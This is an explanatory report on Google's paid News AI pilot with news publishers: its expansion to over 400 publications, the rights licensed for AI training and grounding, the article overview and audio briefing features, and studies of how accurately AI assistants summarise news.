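# Google's paid News AI pilot and its expansion to 400 publications in October 2026

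## What Google announced in October 2026

Through its News AI pilot, Google pays news publishers for the right to use their journalism in experimental features built on generative AI, which is software that composes new text or speech. Google launched the programme in December 2025 with a small group of publishers, most of them newspapers. On 15 October 2026, it announced in a blog post titled *400 publications are now partnering with us* that the programme had grown to more than 400 publications around the world.

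Publishers in the pilot grant Google "enhanced content rights", the parties' term for permissions beyond the ordinary display of articles in search results. Google pays for those rights and uses the material to develop new AI features. The parties did not disclose financial terms, Reuters reported in *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) describes the money as payment for both the delivery and the use of the content. The contracts are private, so outsiders know about them only from the companies' statements and a few unnamed people in the industry.

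Google is so far testing two features in Google News, its site and app for reading headlines from many outlets, according to *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大* (石井, 2026), the Japanese technology site Jetstream's summary of Google's post. The article overview is a short AI-written summary that appears on a participating publication's Google News page. The audio briefing is a spoken AI digest that listeners can customise. Google promised that its AI features would carry clear attribution and direct links to the sources. The pilot does not yet run in Japan.

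### Who joined, and what the 400 counts

Google has put names to only a small part of the 400. The partners that it or the publishers themselves made public around the October announcement fall into these groups:

- **Broadcaster:** CNN, the American news network.
- **Business and political news:** the Financial Times, Forbes, and Axios, an American digital outlet that specialises in very short reports.
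- **State and regional news in the United States:** the Texas Tribune, a nonprofit newsroom that covers Texas politics, and the Post and Courier, a daily paper in Charleston, South Carolina.
- **Local news in the United States:** Shaw Media, which owns community papers in Illinois, and Oil City News, a website in Casper, Wyoming.
- **National and local news in the UK and Ireland:** Reach, the owner of the Mirror and the Express.

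石井 does not list Reach among the new partners, and the evidence that it joined is a joint announcement Reach and Google made two days earlier. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*, reports that the deal is part of the News AI pilot and covers the company's whole UK and Ireland portfolio. CNN (2026) called its own arrangement a multi-year partnership in a statement, and Sicurella (2026), in *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content*, confirms that the network receives payment.

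The 400 publications are individual titles or websites, not companies or contracts. Reach, for example, has more than 120 brands across the UK and Ireland, from national papers such as the Daily Star to local sites such as MyLondon and BelfastLive, according to PPC Land's *Reach deploys AI answer engine as UK publisher races to keep readers*. If Google counts each of them, its agreement with Reach supplied about 30 percent of the total.

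Neither Google nor Reach has listed the titles that the agreement covers, and the number of Reach brands is changing. A month before the deal, Reach proposed closing three of its sites, Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs*).

Other AI companies count in a similar way. When OpenAI announced its agreement with Axios, it said it had partnered with nearly 20 media organisations covering more than 160 news outlets, or about eight outlets per organisation. The same ratio would put Google's 400 publications at roughly 50 companies. This is only a guess at the order of magnitude, because a single group the size of Reach can skew the average, and neither Reuters nor 石井 gives a number of companies. Still, there were probably far fewer than 400 separate negotiations.

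The pilot is also small compared with Google's older schemes for paying the press. Markham Erickson, a Google vice-president for public policy, described two of them in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, an undated post that was online by mid-June 2026. He wrote that Google pays more than 5,500 European publications under Extended News Previews for showing their material in Search. It also pays more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries under News Showcase, which began in 2020 and shows readers panels of publishers' stories. Some publishers may be in more than one scheme, so these figures can't be added to get a total.

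One of the partners Reuters names is CNN, which is owned by Skydance. Reuters' story, as the Canadian channel BNN Bloomberg carried it, opens with the words "Skydance's, the Financial Times, Axios and other publishers", which makes Skydance itself look like a partner. The title of the same web page includes the missing word: "Skydance's CNN". Skydance was formed by Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, CNN's previous owner. *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) dates the closing to 6 October, nine days before Google's post. The merger put CNN and CBS News under one owner (CBS News, *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance*, 2026), but of the two newsrooms, Reuters and 石井 name only CNN as a partner.

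石井 lists the Financial Times among the new arrivals in October, but the paper's chief executive, Jon Slade, had announced the deal on stage at a London conference on 11 February 2026. Slade said the paper was licensing its journalism into "a series of AI pilot projects" and admitted that nobody yet knew quite where they would lead, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*. "New" in the October list must therefore mean new since the launch in December, and the announcement includes at least one agreement that was already eight months old.

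### From a plan for 20 outlets to more than 400

The first public sign of the programme came on 22 July 2025, when Bloomberg Law's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025) cited a person at a media outlet that Google had approached. The person described a pilot that would start with about 20 national news outlets. Google did not confirm the pilot. In *Google Seeks News Publishers For AI Initiative*, a spokesperson told MediaPost that the company was exploring new types of partnerships but declined to discuss specific plans.

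Google then launched the pilot on 10 December 2025. Robby Stein, who runs product for Google Search, and Jaffer Zaidi, who runs its news partnerships, named nine of the first partners in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (2025): Der Spiegel in Germany, El País in Spain, Folha de S. Paulo in Brazil, Infobae in Argentina, Kompas in Indonesia, the Guardian in Britain, the Times of India, the Washington Post and the Washington Examiner. They added "among others", so the number at launch could well have been near the 20 in the July report. Most of the nine are big titles with a national readership, which also fits that report.

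The same post also mentioned deals under which the Associated Press, Yonhap in South Korea, Antara in Indonesia and Estadão in Brazil were to supply real-time information to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Stein and Zaidi presented these deals separately from the new programme, though people sometimes count them as part of the pilot.

Press Gazette, the British trade publication for journalism, noted at the time that OpenAI and Microsoft had spoken of licensing when they signed publishers, but Google's launch post did not. Ponsford (2025), in *Google announces AI deals with publishers*, observed that Google instead described the deals as an extension of existing partnerships, which then mostly meant News Showcase. Slade used the word "licensing" two months later, and by October Reuters was describing the whole programme as one in which publishers license their content.

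Two days after the launch, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News AI-Powered Article Overviews Go Live For Some Publishers* (2025) showed a screenshot of overviews live on the Washington Post's page in Google News.

The dates of the pilot's growth in 2026 are clearer than the reasons for it. At the London conference in February, Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, said the company planned both "more focused deals" and "a slightly more scaled approach". By mid-June, according to Erickson, the pilot included more than 200 publications, and four months later it included more than 400. If all of Reach's brands count, that publisher alone could account for over half of the increase since June.

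Google may have pressured publishers to join as well as inviting them. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* cites a late June report by The Information, a technology news site, in which a single unnamed source said that publishers who stayed out of the pilot would eventually lose an older annual fee. In August, *The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026) reported that Google was offering confidential deals to most major UK news publishers. If both accounts are right, part of the growth came from publishers Google was already paying, and the rise from 200 to 400 overstates how many new relationships it formed.

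The October total may rise, since Erickson wrote in the first half of 2026 that Google expected to expand the programme "this year and next".

### What a visit is worth, and what an AI answer changes

Publishers would want such a deal because of how news sites make money from search engines. Google's software copies pages from across the web and keeps an index of them. When someone types a query, Google Search returns a ranked list of links with a line or two of text under each. A click on one of those links is a referral, and a site's referral traffic is the total number of such clicks.

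Publishers earn money from visits in two main ways. Advertisers pay according to how many people see or click the advertisements on a page, and a small share of the visitors who see a paywall or newsletter form end up subscribing. Fewer visits mean fewer advertisements to sell and fewer chances to gain subscribers. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Reach CEO Piers North says AI approach ‘mixture of courtship and courts’* that part of Reach's fall in revenue in 2025 came from a drop in visits from Google Discover, a feed of stories on smartphones. By July the company was planning on the assumption that its Google traffic was "unlikely to recover", according to VideoWeek (2026).

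For about two decades this amounted to an unwritten trade. As Ponsford describes it in *The prisoner's dilemma*, Google copied whole websites without paying and sent readers back in return. With AI-written answers, Google still copies the sites but sends fewer readers back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask when a rail strike begins, and that 300 of them used to click through to a newspaper. If Google now prints the date at the top of the page and only 100 still click, the newspaper has lost two thirds of its income from that query, even though the answer may have come from its own reporting. The industry calls a query that ends on Google's own page a zero-click search.

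Google puts AI-written text in several places, and the deals make little sense until one can tell them apart:

- **Google Search** is the general search engine. It is also changing: Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to Search* (2026) describes how some queries now take users into an interactive AI interface instead of the familiar list of links.
- **AI Overviews** are AI-written answers that sit above the links in ordinary search results.
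- **AI Mode** is a conversational version of Search. The user asks, reads a generated answer with links in it, and can ask a follow-up question.
- **Gemini** is the name of Google's family of AI models and also of the chatbot app that runs on them. A person can use the app without going near Search.
- **Google News** deals only in journalism. It gathers headlines and gives each publication a page of its own, and Google chose it as the first place to try the pilot's features.

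The names "article overview" and "AI Overviews" are unfortunately similar. An article overview summarises one article and appears on the Google News page of a publication that has signed up for the pilot. An AI Overview answers a query on any subject and can draw on many websites, whether or not their owners have a contract with Google.

The AI systems behind these features can use an article in two different ways. One is **training**, in which developers run enormous amounts of text through a model. The model predicts each next word, and after each prediction the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each article therefore has a small effect on those numbers. The finished model does not look the article up, usually cannot identify it as a source, and has no information about events after its training data ends.

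**Grounding** happens later, when someone asks a question. The system searches for relevant documents and gives the model their text along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The system can link to the documents because it has a record of which ones it fetched. A question about last night's council vote needs grounding because a model trained months ago can't contain the result.

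Grounding and training affect publishers differently. Grounding depends on a steady supply of fresh reporting, so a publisher who stops supplying it withdraws something Google needs every day. Training can draw on decades of old articles, and a publisher cannot practically remove them once the training is done. Piers North, Reach's chief executive, mentioned both the company's real-time reporting and its archives in the announcement of the Google deal.

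Google treats training and grounding differently when it talks about money. In a June 2026 policy paper, it defended training on publicly available web pages as legally protected, though it said responsible developers should let site owners opt out. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reports that the paper also said Google was trying out partnerships with websites whose content makes AI answers fresher and more accurate through grounding. Those partnerships belong to the AI contribution pilot, which is open to sites outside the news business and which Erickson lists separately from the News AI pilot.

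It is less clear whether the News AI pilot covers training, grounding or both. Erickson mentioned neither when describing it, only enhanced rights, special delivery methods and experimental features. Ponsford reported in August that the confidential offers to UK publishers included access to their content for training, grounding and AI Mode.

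## What publishers license to Google

The owner of an article can permit one use of it and refuse another. For example, a newspaper might let Google show an article's first paragraph in search results but not convert the full text to audio. The phrase "enhanced content rights" doesn't specify which uses the News AI pilot covers, but the companies' wording and the features shown so far give some clues.

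### The wording of the deals

Google has changed its wording since the launch. In December 2025, Stein and Zaidi wrote that Google pays its commercial partners for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". An API, or application programming interface, connects two computer systems, so a publisher can use one to send articles straight to Google. Strictly, that sentence described Google's existing deals with more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers. Stein and Zaidi did not mention the pilot until the next paragraph, but Tobitt and other journalists have since applied the phrase to it.

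By August 2026 the wording had changed from "display" rights to "content" rights. A spokesperson told Ponsford that the pilot pays for enhanced content rights and specialised delivery, and enables experimental AI features. The change may be only stylistic, but the newer term is broader. A display right lets Google show something to a reader, such as a longer extract, while a content right could also cover uses that no reader sees, including training.

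CNN and Reach both use the newer phrase, so Google probably supplied the wording or agreed it with them. Reach says its deal covers its whole UK and Ireland portfolio, but doesn't say how Google may use the content. CNN's description is vaguer. Sicurella reports that Google will use CNN's work to develop AI features and to explore how AI tools can bring the network new audiences, but that it is unclear which Google products will use that work. CNN also said the deal fits a strategy of safeguarding its intellectual property, which could be true of a deal of almost any scope, since a company can protect its rights by charging for them.

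Jon Slade of the Financial Times instead spoke of licensing the paper's journalism "into a series of AI pilot projects". Read narrowly, this could mean that Google may use the articles only in those projects and would need new permission for anything else, which would make the deal more restrictive than CNN's or Reach's. But Slade did not name the projects, and he was giving a conference speech, so his wording is weak evidence of what the contract says.

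### Nine uses of an article

Google indexes news articles, links to them and shows short snippets whether or not it has a deal with the publisher. Under the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, links and "very short extracts" need no authorisation, but some other uses do, according to Google's help page for publishers, *The Extended News Previews Program*. The directive doesn't define how short an extract must be, as Google pointed out when it began offering to pay European publishers for longer previews. The American and British partners in the pilot publish mainly under other laws, but the European scheme is still a useful guide to what Google has been willing to display free and what it has been willing to pay for.

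A deal that covers how articles are delivered to Google can give it more material even if readers see no more of it than before. In ordinary crawling, Google's software visits a web page and extracts the article from the surrounding menus and advertisements. Through an API, the publisher's system sends the headline, text, author and time of publication as labelled fields, and it can send a correction as soon as an editor makes one. It can also send text that a crawler can't reach, such as subscriber-only articles or archives that were never on the web.

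The table sorts nine uses by the public evidence for each. "Known" means Google has confirmed the use, and "reported" means journalists have described it but Google has not confirmed it.

| Use | Does the pilot cover it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing and linking | Undisclosed | Google already does this without a deal |
| Snippets of a line or two | Undisclosed | Google already does this without a deal |
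| Longer display | Reported | Tobitt applies the phrase "extended display rights" to the pilot; the permitted length is unknown |
| Delivery through an API | Known in part | Google confirms "specialised delivery", but not which partners use an API |
| Paywalled or archive text | Undisclosed | Reach's chief executive mentioned archives when announcing its deal, without giving terms |
| Summarising | Known | Google is testing article overviews |
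| Audio | Known | Google is testing audio briefings |
| Grounding in Gemini or Search | Reported | Ponsford lists grounding and AI Mode; The Information places article overviews in Gemini |
| Training | Reported | Ponsford lists it; PYMNTS relays a source who said the rights could include it |

Summarising and grounding are more alike than they appear in the table. To produce an article overview, a model has to receive the article's text and write from it, which is grounding on a single document. It is unclear whether Google may do the same outside Google News. This matters to publishers because someone who sees an overview has already opened the publication's page, while someone who asks Gemini a question may never learn which newspapers supplied the answer.

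Google's posts place the overviews only in Google News, and its deals for real-time news in Gemini are separate from the pilot. This is weak evidence that a pilot contract doesn't automatically extend to Gemini. The two press reports in the table are evidence against this, though they rely largely on people who weren't authorized to speak publicly.

Publishers also don't own everything they print. A news page may contain agency copy, a freelancer's photograph or a syndicated column, and a publisher can license only the rights it holds. A Google executive told British lawmakers in January that licensing is "incredibly fluid", and that a developer can't easily tell who has licensed a work to whom and for how long. Neither Reuters nor Sicurella mentions how the CNN deal treats material CNN doesn't own.

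### What Google told Parliament it would pay for

That executive was Roxanne Carter, who leads Google's policy work on AI, copyright and news. She gave evidence on 13 January 2026, a month after the pilot began, to a House of Lords inquiry into AI and copyright. The transcript is the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026).

The chair, Baroness Keeley, asked whether rights holders should be paid when AI systems use their work. When pressed, Carter said Google should not have to pay to train on content that is freely available on the web. She argued that a model analyses huge amounts of text for statistical patterns and is neither a database nor an information retrieval system. But she said Google would pay for access to content it could not otherwise use, such as archives, specialised datasets, material held off the open web and material whose owners had opted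 out of training.

This makes the price depend on whether an article is behind a paywall rather than on what Google does with it. Suppose a newspaper publishes two investigations of equal length, one free to read and one behind a paywall, and Google trains a model on both. On Carter's account, the newspaper can charge for the second but not the first, although the model may learn just as much from each. One coherent defence is that a reader may have to pay to enter a library but owes nothing extra for learning from the books. However, this approach gives publishers a reason to put their work behind paywalls.

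Google pays for some of the text it trains on, but describes the payment as a fee for access. Carter told the committee that Google was making deals for licensed content as it gathered training data, and that it had signed a deal with the book publisher Bloomsbury partly to get British material into its models.

In the same answer, she gave the News AI pilot as one of several examples of Google's licensing and said the company was keen to extend it to more news publishers in the coming months. She did not say whether the pilot's articles would be used for training, but she named the Financial Times, the BBC and the Daily Telegraph as sites that had used Google's control for opting out of training. Slade announced the Financial Times's deal four weeks later. By then, the paper's articles were in one of the categories that Google says it will pay for. A sale of training rights would therefore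 be consistent with Google's stated policy, but the paper may have licensed only display and summaries.

Carter's rule is harder to apply to the Guardian, because most of its website is free to read. If Google believes it can train on open pages without paying, it must be paying the Guardian for something else. That could be the right to show longer excerpts, a feed, archive material, or permission to use pages that the Guardian has closed to training.

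Guy Gadney, who runs the British AI studio Charismatic.ai and appeared beside Carter, distinguished between two things a rights holder may want to prevent, the collection of a work and particular uses of it afterwards. Payment for access deals with collection. Once Google holds the text, only the law and the terms of the contract limit what it does with it.

Carter wanted Parliament to create a commercial exception for text and data mining, which would let companies copy works for computer analysis without permission. Britain already has such an exception for non-commercial research. She argued that with a wider exception, companies would know what they were paying for and would make more deals. But the committee's report, published on 6 March, urged the government to reject a broad commercial exception, according to PPC Land (2026).

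### "Expressive" and "non-expressive" outputs

Google also divides AI answers into "expressive" and "non-expressive" outputs, according to *The Rundown*, an analysis of the hearing by the media and marketing trade publication Digiday. Digiday describes an expressive output as one that carries a publisher's brand, a link or an attribution. It may be subject to copyright, so Google might pay for it. A non-expressive output has none of these, and in Google's view it does not attract copyright or call for payment. Carter's answers in the transcript do not include these terms.

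Taken literally, this is a poor test of copying, because copyright protects the way an author expresses something but not the underlying facts. If a chatbot reproduced three paragraphs of an investigation word for word without naming the source, the output would count as non-expressive because it has no brand or link, even though it is clearly copied. A sentence that only states a fact, such as "The council voted 7–4 to close the library", would count as expressive if the chatbot linked to the local paper.

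Google decides whether an answer carries a link, so the test would also give it an incentive to remove the credit and avoid owing money. An unnamed publishing executive told Digiday that leaving out the source doesn't change how much value Google took from the journalism.

The terms have a more defensible meaning in copyright debates, where a "non-expressive use" is usually one in which a machine copies a work but no person reads the author's wording, as when software builds a search index or checks essays for plagiarism. This definition separates training a model from showing text to a reader, which is close to what Carter argued. Digiday may have been summarizing a similar position. The definition would not settle how to treat a close copy of an article produced by a trained model. Carter told the committee that such copies had been a very rare problem in early models and that filters now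 control it.

On either version, the pilot's features are the kind for which Google accepts that payment may be due, because it has promised that they will carry clear attribution and links.

Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group for publishers, rejects Google's approach. She told Digiday that what Google is willing to pay for is "mostly immaterial" because the law determines whether it must pay for training material, and in her view the law requires it to. She is right that a company can't set its own legal obligations by announcing a policy. But courts are still considering whether training on copyrighted work without permission is lawful, and she assumes it isn't. Until they settle the question, Google's policy determines which deals a publisher can get without suing.

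### The June report on training rights

On 25 June 2026, Ann Gehan reported in The Information that Google was negotiating hard with publishers. She wrote that it had been pitching them on the pilot for some months, partly by offering promotion in article overviews in Google News and Gemini.

According to PYMNTS, a business news site, Gehan's unnamed source said Google was asking publishers that joined for broad rights to use their content, which could include training its AI models. Publishers that declined would eventually lose the annual fee Google now pays them for featuring their articles in Google News, because Google planned to end that programme.

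In the reply that PYMNTS quotes, Google did not deny either point or mention training or the older fee. Its spokesperson said people's news preferences were changing and that the company was expanding its partnerships through the pilot to "explore how AI can drive more engaged audiences".

A single anonymous source is a weak basis for a claim about hundreds of contracts. The phrase "could include" is also cautious, and might mean either an explicit training clause or a general grant of rights broad enough to permit training. Ponsford's reporting in August strengthens the case because he stated outright that the confidential British offers included access for training. But he did not publish a contract, and some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets.

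The reported demand seems to contradict Carter, because Google has little reason to ask for a licence to train on open web pages if it doesn't need one. There are at least two possible explanations. The pilot may also cover paywalled, archived or opted-out text, for which Carter accepted that Google should make deals. Or Google may believe that it needs no licence but want one to avoid a lawsuit, in case the courts disagree.

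The second explanation has some support from people who know the offers. One publisher told Ponsford that Google was at least trying to establish a legal basis for using publishers' material in AI. A source with close knowledge of Google called the arrangements "no-sue deals". Both explanations could be true, since a broad grant of rights would serve both purposes.

#### Is the older fee News Showcase?

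PYMNTS doesn't name the scheme, but it is almost certainly Showcase. A fee for featuring articles in Google News matches Showcase's panels of stories, but not Extended News Previews, which concerns Search. Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, an American trade body for online publishers, also made the connection when he spoke to Ponsford. He said a publisher has its Showcase income "built into your annual plan" and may have to lay off journalists if it refuses the new deal and loses that income. Ponsford reports that Google was offering the AI deals to all its Showcase partners in Britain.

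Whether Google will end Showcase is less certain. Ponsford asked if the AI deals were replacing it, and the spokesperson said Google continues to work with publishers through Showcase and renews its agreements. This suggests Google won't close Showcase immediately, but it doesn't rule out what the source described. The spokesperson promised nothing about future years, and Google could renew contracts in 2026 and let them lapse later.

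A second reported condition is that publishers stay in AI Overviews. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) cites a New York Post report that Google has threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot if they opt out of that feature. If that is right, a publisher joining a programme for Google News may also have to leave its articles available to a much larger product in Search.

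### The terms only a contract could settle

What a publisher gives up depends partly on how long the permission lasts, as well as on which uses it covers. Ponsford understands that the British deals run for two years and that Google presents them as take-it-or-leave-it offers. One major publisher told him that it could leave with 90 days' notice. CNN's partnership is "multi-year", with no number of years specified.

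The notice period protects a publisher much better against some uses than others. If a newspaper gives notice on 1 March and its deal ends on 30 May, Google can stop writing overviews of its articles and shut off the feed from 31 May. But if Google trained a model on the newspaper's archive in April, the model's parameters will still reflect those articles. The contract would have to state whether Google may keep offering that model, and whether it may train the next one on copies it still holds.

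A publisher would also struggle to check that Google had deleted its articles. When committee members pressed Carter on how precisely Google could account for its training data, she said it worked with broad categories, such as licensed content, crawled content and public datasets, rather than individual web addresses. She was explaining why Google could not publish a full list, so a publisher might still secure better records through a private contract.

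Google also makes new material from the articles. This includes summaries and audio scripts, and may include embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning so that software can find related text. Google could use one model's summaries to train another model, or keep records of which stories listeners skip. A clause that covers only "content" could let Google keep all of this after the articles are removed.

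Exclusivity seems to be a smaller worry. CNN already supplies reporting to Meta's chatbot and told Reuters that it has multiple commercial partnerships, so its deal with Google evidently allows others. It is harder to tell whether Google may pass the material on, for example to businesses that build their own products on Gemini.

Publishers could lose the most from the clauses that limit lawsuits. Ponsford understands that the contracts include non-disclosure agreements and no-sue clauses, but he does not report what the no-sue clauses cover. A promise not to sue over the licensed uses during the two years would be fairly ordinary. A release of past claims would be much more valuable to Google, which has trained models on open web pages without paying and maintains that it was entitled to. If the release were also permanent, Google could decline to renew after paying two years of fees, and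 a publisher would still have no right to sue over anything copied before the publisher signed.

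## The AI features built with the content

Google has shown what article overviews and audio briefings look like but has explained little about how they work, so outsiders have to infer some of the technical steps.

### Article overviews

Glenn Gabe, a search traffic consultant, found article overviews on the Washington Post's Google News page on 11 December 2025, a day after the launch, according to PPC Land. The image and description that Search Engine Roundtable republished show the label "Story previews" at the top, followed by a notice that AI had written the text, the preview, and a prominent link to the Post's article.

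After the Post publishes a story, Google's software gets the text, either by crawling the page or through a feed, and a language model writes the preview from it. Google has not said which model it uses, whether the model receives the whole article or only the part outside the paywall, or whether an editor checks the preview before readers see it.

Google probably writes each preview once and stores it, because that takes much less computing than writing a new one for every visitor. If so, previews could become outdated when articles are corrected. For example, if the Post lowers a death toll from 12 to 9 an hour after publication, the preview will still show 12 above the link to the corrected article unless Google's system detects the change and rewrites it.

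The link opens the article on the Post's site, where its advertisements and paywall presumably work as usual. Google says the overviews give people more context before they click through, which assumes that they do click. A good preview of a subscriber-only article might persuade someone to pay, or it might give them all the information they wanted.

The Post may have little control over the page where these features appear. PPC Land reports that Google switched to automatically generated publication pages in March 2025 and removed publishers' control over their logos, titles and custom sections. A pilot contract could restore some of that control, but Google has not said that it does.

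Few people are likely to come across an overview by chance. At launch, the feature did not appear in Search or the rest of Google News, according to Computing's *Google launches pilot of AI-powered article overviews on select news*, and in October 石井 still described it as appearing only on publications' own pages. Neither 石井 nor Stein and Zaidi lists the countries or languages it works in.

AI Overviews, by comparison, had more than 2 billion monthly users by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land. Google added a third kind of written summary to its Discover feed in July 2025. Each Discover summary recaps one story from several outlets and shows their logos in place of a single headline, according to Computing.

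| Feature | What the AI works from | Where people find it | How it shows its sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article overview | One article | A participating publication's Google News page | A prominent link to that article |
| Audio briefing | Several news stories | The Listen tab of the Google News app | A headline and a button for the featured article |
| Discover summary | Several outlets' reports of one story | The Discover feed in Google's search app | The outlets' logos and citations |
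| AI Overview | Pages from across the web | The top of ordinary search results | Links to some of the pages |

The number of sources affects what a publisher can gain from a summary. An article overview has only one link, so any click goes to the publication that did the reporting, while several outlets compete for the same click in a Discover summary or an AI Overview.

### Audio briefings

The audio briefing began rolling out to phones a week after the overviews. 9to5Google's *‘Google News Audio Briefing’ rolling out with new Listen tab on Android* describes the 17 December 2025 edition, which ran for 13 minutes and covered six stories. Two AI voices introduced themselves as the hosts and discussed the news like a podcast.

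Google has described only the finished audio. Its systems presumably choose the stories, gather articles about each one, have a language model write a script for two speakers, and convert the script to speech. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, each story would get a little over 300 words, about as much as a short news article and far more than a search snippet.

While a story plays, the app shows its headline and a button marked "See featured article". A second button leads to other outlets' coverage. The listener can skip to the next story, change the speed or leave the briefing running while using another app. The menu includes a notice that AI can make mistakes.

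Someone who listens while driving or washing up won't see these links, and will learn which newspaper did the reporting only if the hosts name it. Google promised clear attribution for both features, but has not said whether that includes a spoken credit for every story.

It is also unclear whether the briefing uses only partners' work. In December, the hosts told listeners that it drew on "dozens of newsrooms", more than the nine partners Google had named. According to 9to5Google, the featured articles came from publications in the pilot. If the script also uses reporting from outside the pilot, a local paper could break a story and the button could send listeners to a national partner that followed it up.

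In August 2026, Google let listeners choose the topics in their briefings. In *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*, Loew (2026) also promised "deeper dives into key stories" thanks to the publishers in the pilot. This suggests that the partners' articles add detail to a briefing that could exist without them. This may be because the enhanced rights let Google use more of an article's text, but Loew does not explain the connection.

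The briefings started in the United States on Android phones. People elsewhere could get them by setting their news region to the US, according to Android Authority's *Google News now reads your headlines aloud, but there’s a catch* (2025). PhoneArena's *Extra, Extra, read all about it!* said an iPhone version would follow soon, but Loew's announcement eight months later mentioned topic selection only on Android. It is unclear how far the feature has spread since then.

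### What would count as "more engaged audiences"

Neither Google nor any partner appears to have published results showing whether the pilot is producing the "more engaged audiences" Google hopes for. The launch post, Loew's update and 石井's account of the October announcement include no figures for clicks, reading time or listening.

In the same launch post, Google did publish a result for another feature, Preferred Sources, which lets people pick the outlets they want to see more often in Search. Stein and Zaidi reported that people click on a site twice as much, on average, after picking it. The figure is hard to interpret, because people tend to pick a site when they are already becoming more interested in it. But it shows that Google can measure this kind of behaviour and is willing to publish a number.

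Computing wrote that Google acknowledges article overviews may reduce the share of people who click through. Stein and Zaidi's post contains no such statement, and Computing doesn't quote one. The inference is reasonable because Google is paying the publishers, but it isn't evidence that a smaller share of readers have clicked through.

"Engagement" can also rise while a publisher's audience shrinks. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people open a newspaper's Google News page. Without overviews, 400 of them click on an article and stay for an average of one minute. With overviews, only 250 click, but they stay for an average of two minutes because they already know the story interests them. Average reading time doubles and total reading time rises from 400 minutes to 500, but the newspaper loses 150 visits and the chance to show those people an advertisement or a subscription offer.

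A useful report would give the share of people who click, the time they spend on the article, how many come back within a month, and how many subscribe or sign up for a newsletter. For the briefings, it would add how many listeners finish and how many open a featured article. It would also need a fair comparison. Google could show overviews to a random half of a page's visitors and compare the two groups, which would separate the effect of the feature from that of a busy news week. A publisher can't easily run this test alone because its site doesn't record the people who read the preview and left without clicking.

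Bloomberg's *Google Pitches AI News Summary Tool to Skittish Media Outlets* (2026) reports that Google got a cool reception when it demonstrated another summarising tool, Summarizer API, to outlets including the Washington Post in New York in February. The tool is probably separate from the pilot, because a manager who worked on Chrome applications gave the demonstration.

### How accurately AI systems summarise news

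An inaccurate preview could harm the newspaper whose name appears beside it. The largest test of how AI systems handle news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. They judged the answers on accuracy, quotations, sourcing and context, on whether the assistant separated fact from opinion, and on whether it added opinions of its own.

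The sample contained 2,709 responses from the free consumer versions of AI assistants, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the responses and an issue of any size in 81 percent. Twenty percent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, according to an EBU press release (2025).

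Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76 percent of its responses. Most of these involved sourcing, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attribution. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of Gemini's responses, against less than 25 percent for each of the other assistants. If the 76 percent includes all of those, only about 4 percent of Gemini's responses had significant issues but none with sourcing. Gemini could still have often got facts wrong, because one response could have both kinds of issue.

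ASIS International reports that the rate of significant issues fell from 51 percent in a February 2025 BBC study to 37 percent in the EBU study. The 37 percent figure seems to cover only the BBC's part of the EBU study, since the rate for all the broadcasters was 45 percent. The assistants in the study are now more than a year old, so these percentages are a poor guide to the error rate of current models.

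The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study. It was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, and in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows. Other groups have since run narrower tests:

- The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims, but the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*.
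- Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested five models over ten weeks and found persistent failures on civic facts that change with time, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.
- Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but missed context, and in doing so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

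All of these tests use open questions, which are harder than summarising one supplied article. One of Gemini's errors in the EBU study concerned changes to a law on disposable vapes. To answer a question about such a law, an assistant has to work out which country the user means, find the relevant documents, separate current rules from older ones, reconcile any disagreements and attach each claim to the right source. It can fail at any of these steps. If Google gives a model one article about the law, the model only has to shorten it faithfully, and the software that supplied the article can add the link itself. Gemini's 72 percent is therefore probably weak evidence about article overviews.

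A model can still make serious mistakes at the easier task. It can turn an allegation into a fact, drop the word "not", or faithfully summarise an article that is out of date. The Columbia Journalism Review gives an example from Discover, where Google's AI wrote the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" for an article in the technology magazine PCMag that reported the opposite. Google says such lines are titles for trending topics, but they often link to just one story. The system that wrote them may work differently from article overviews, so the example shows only that this kind of error can reach readers.

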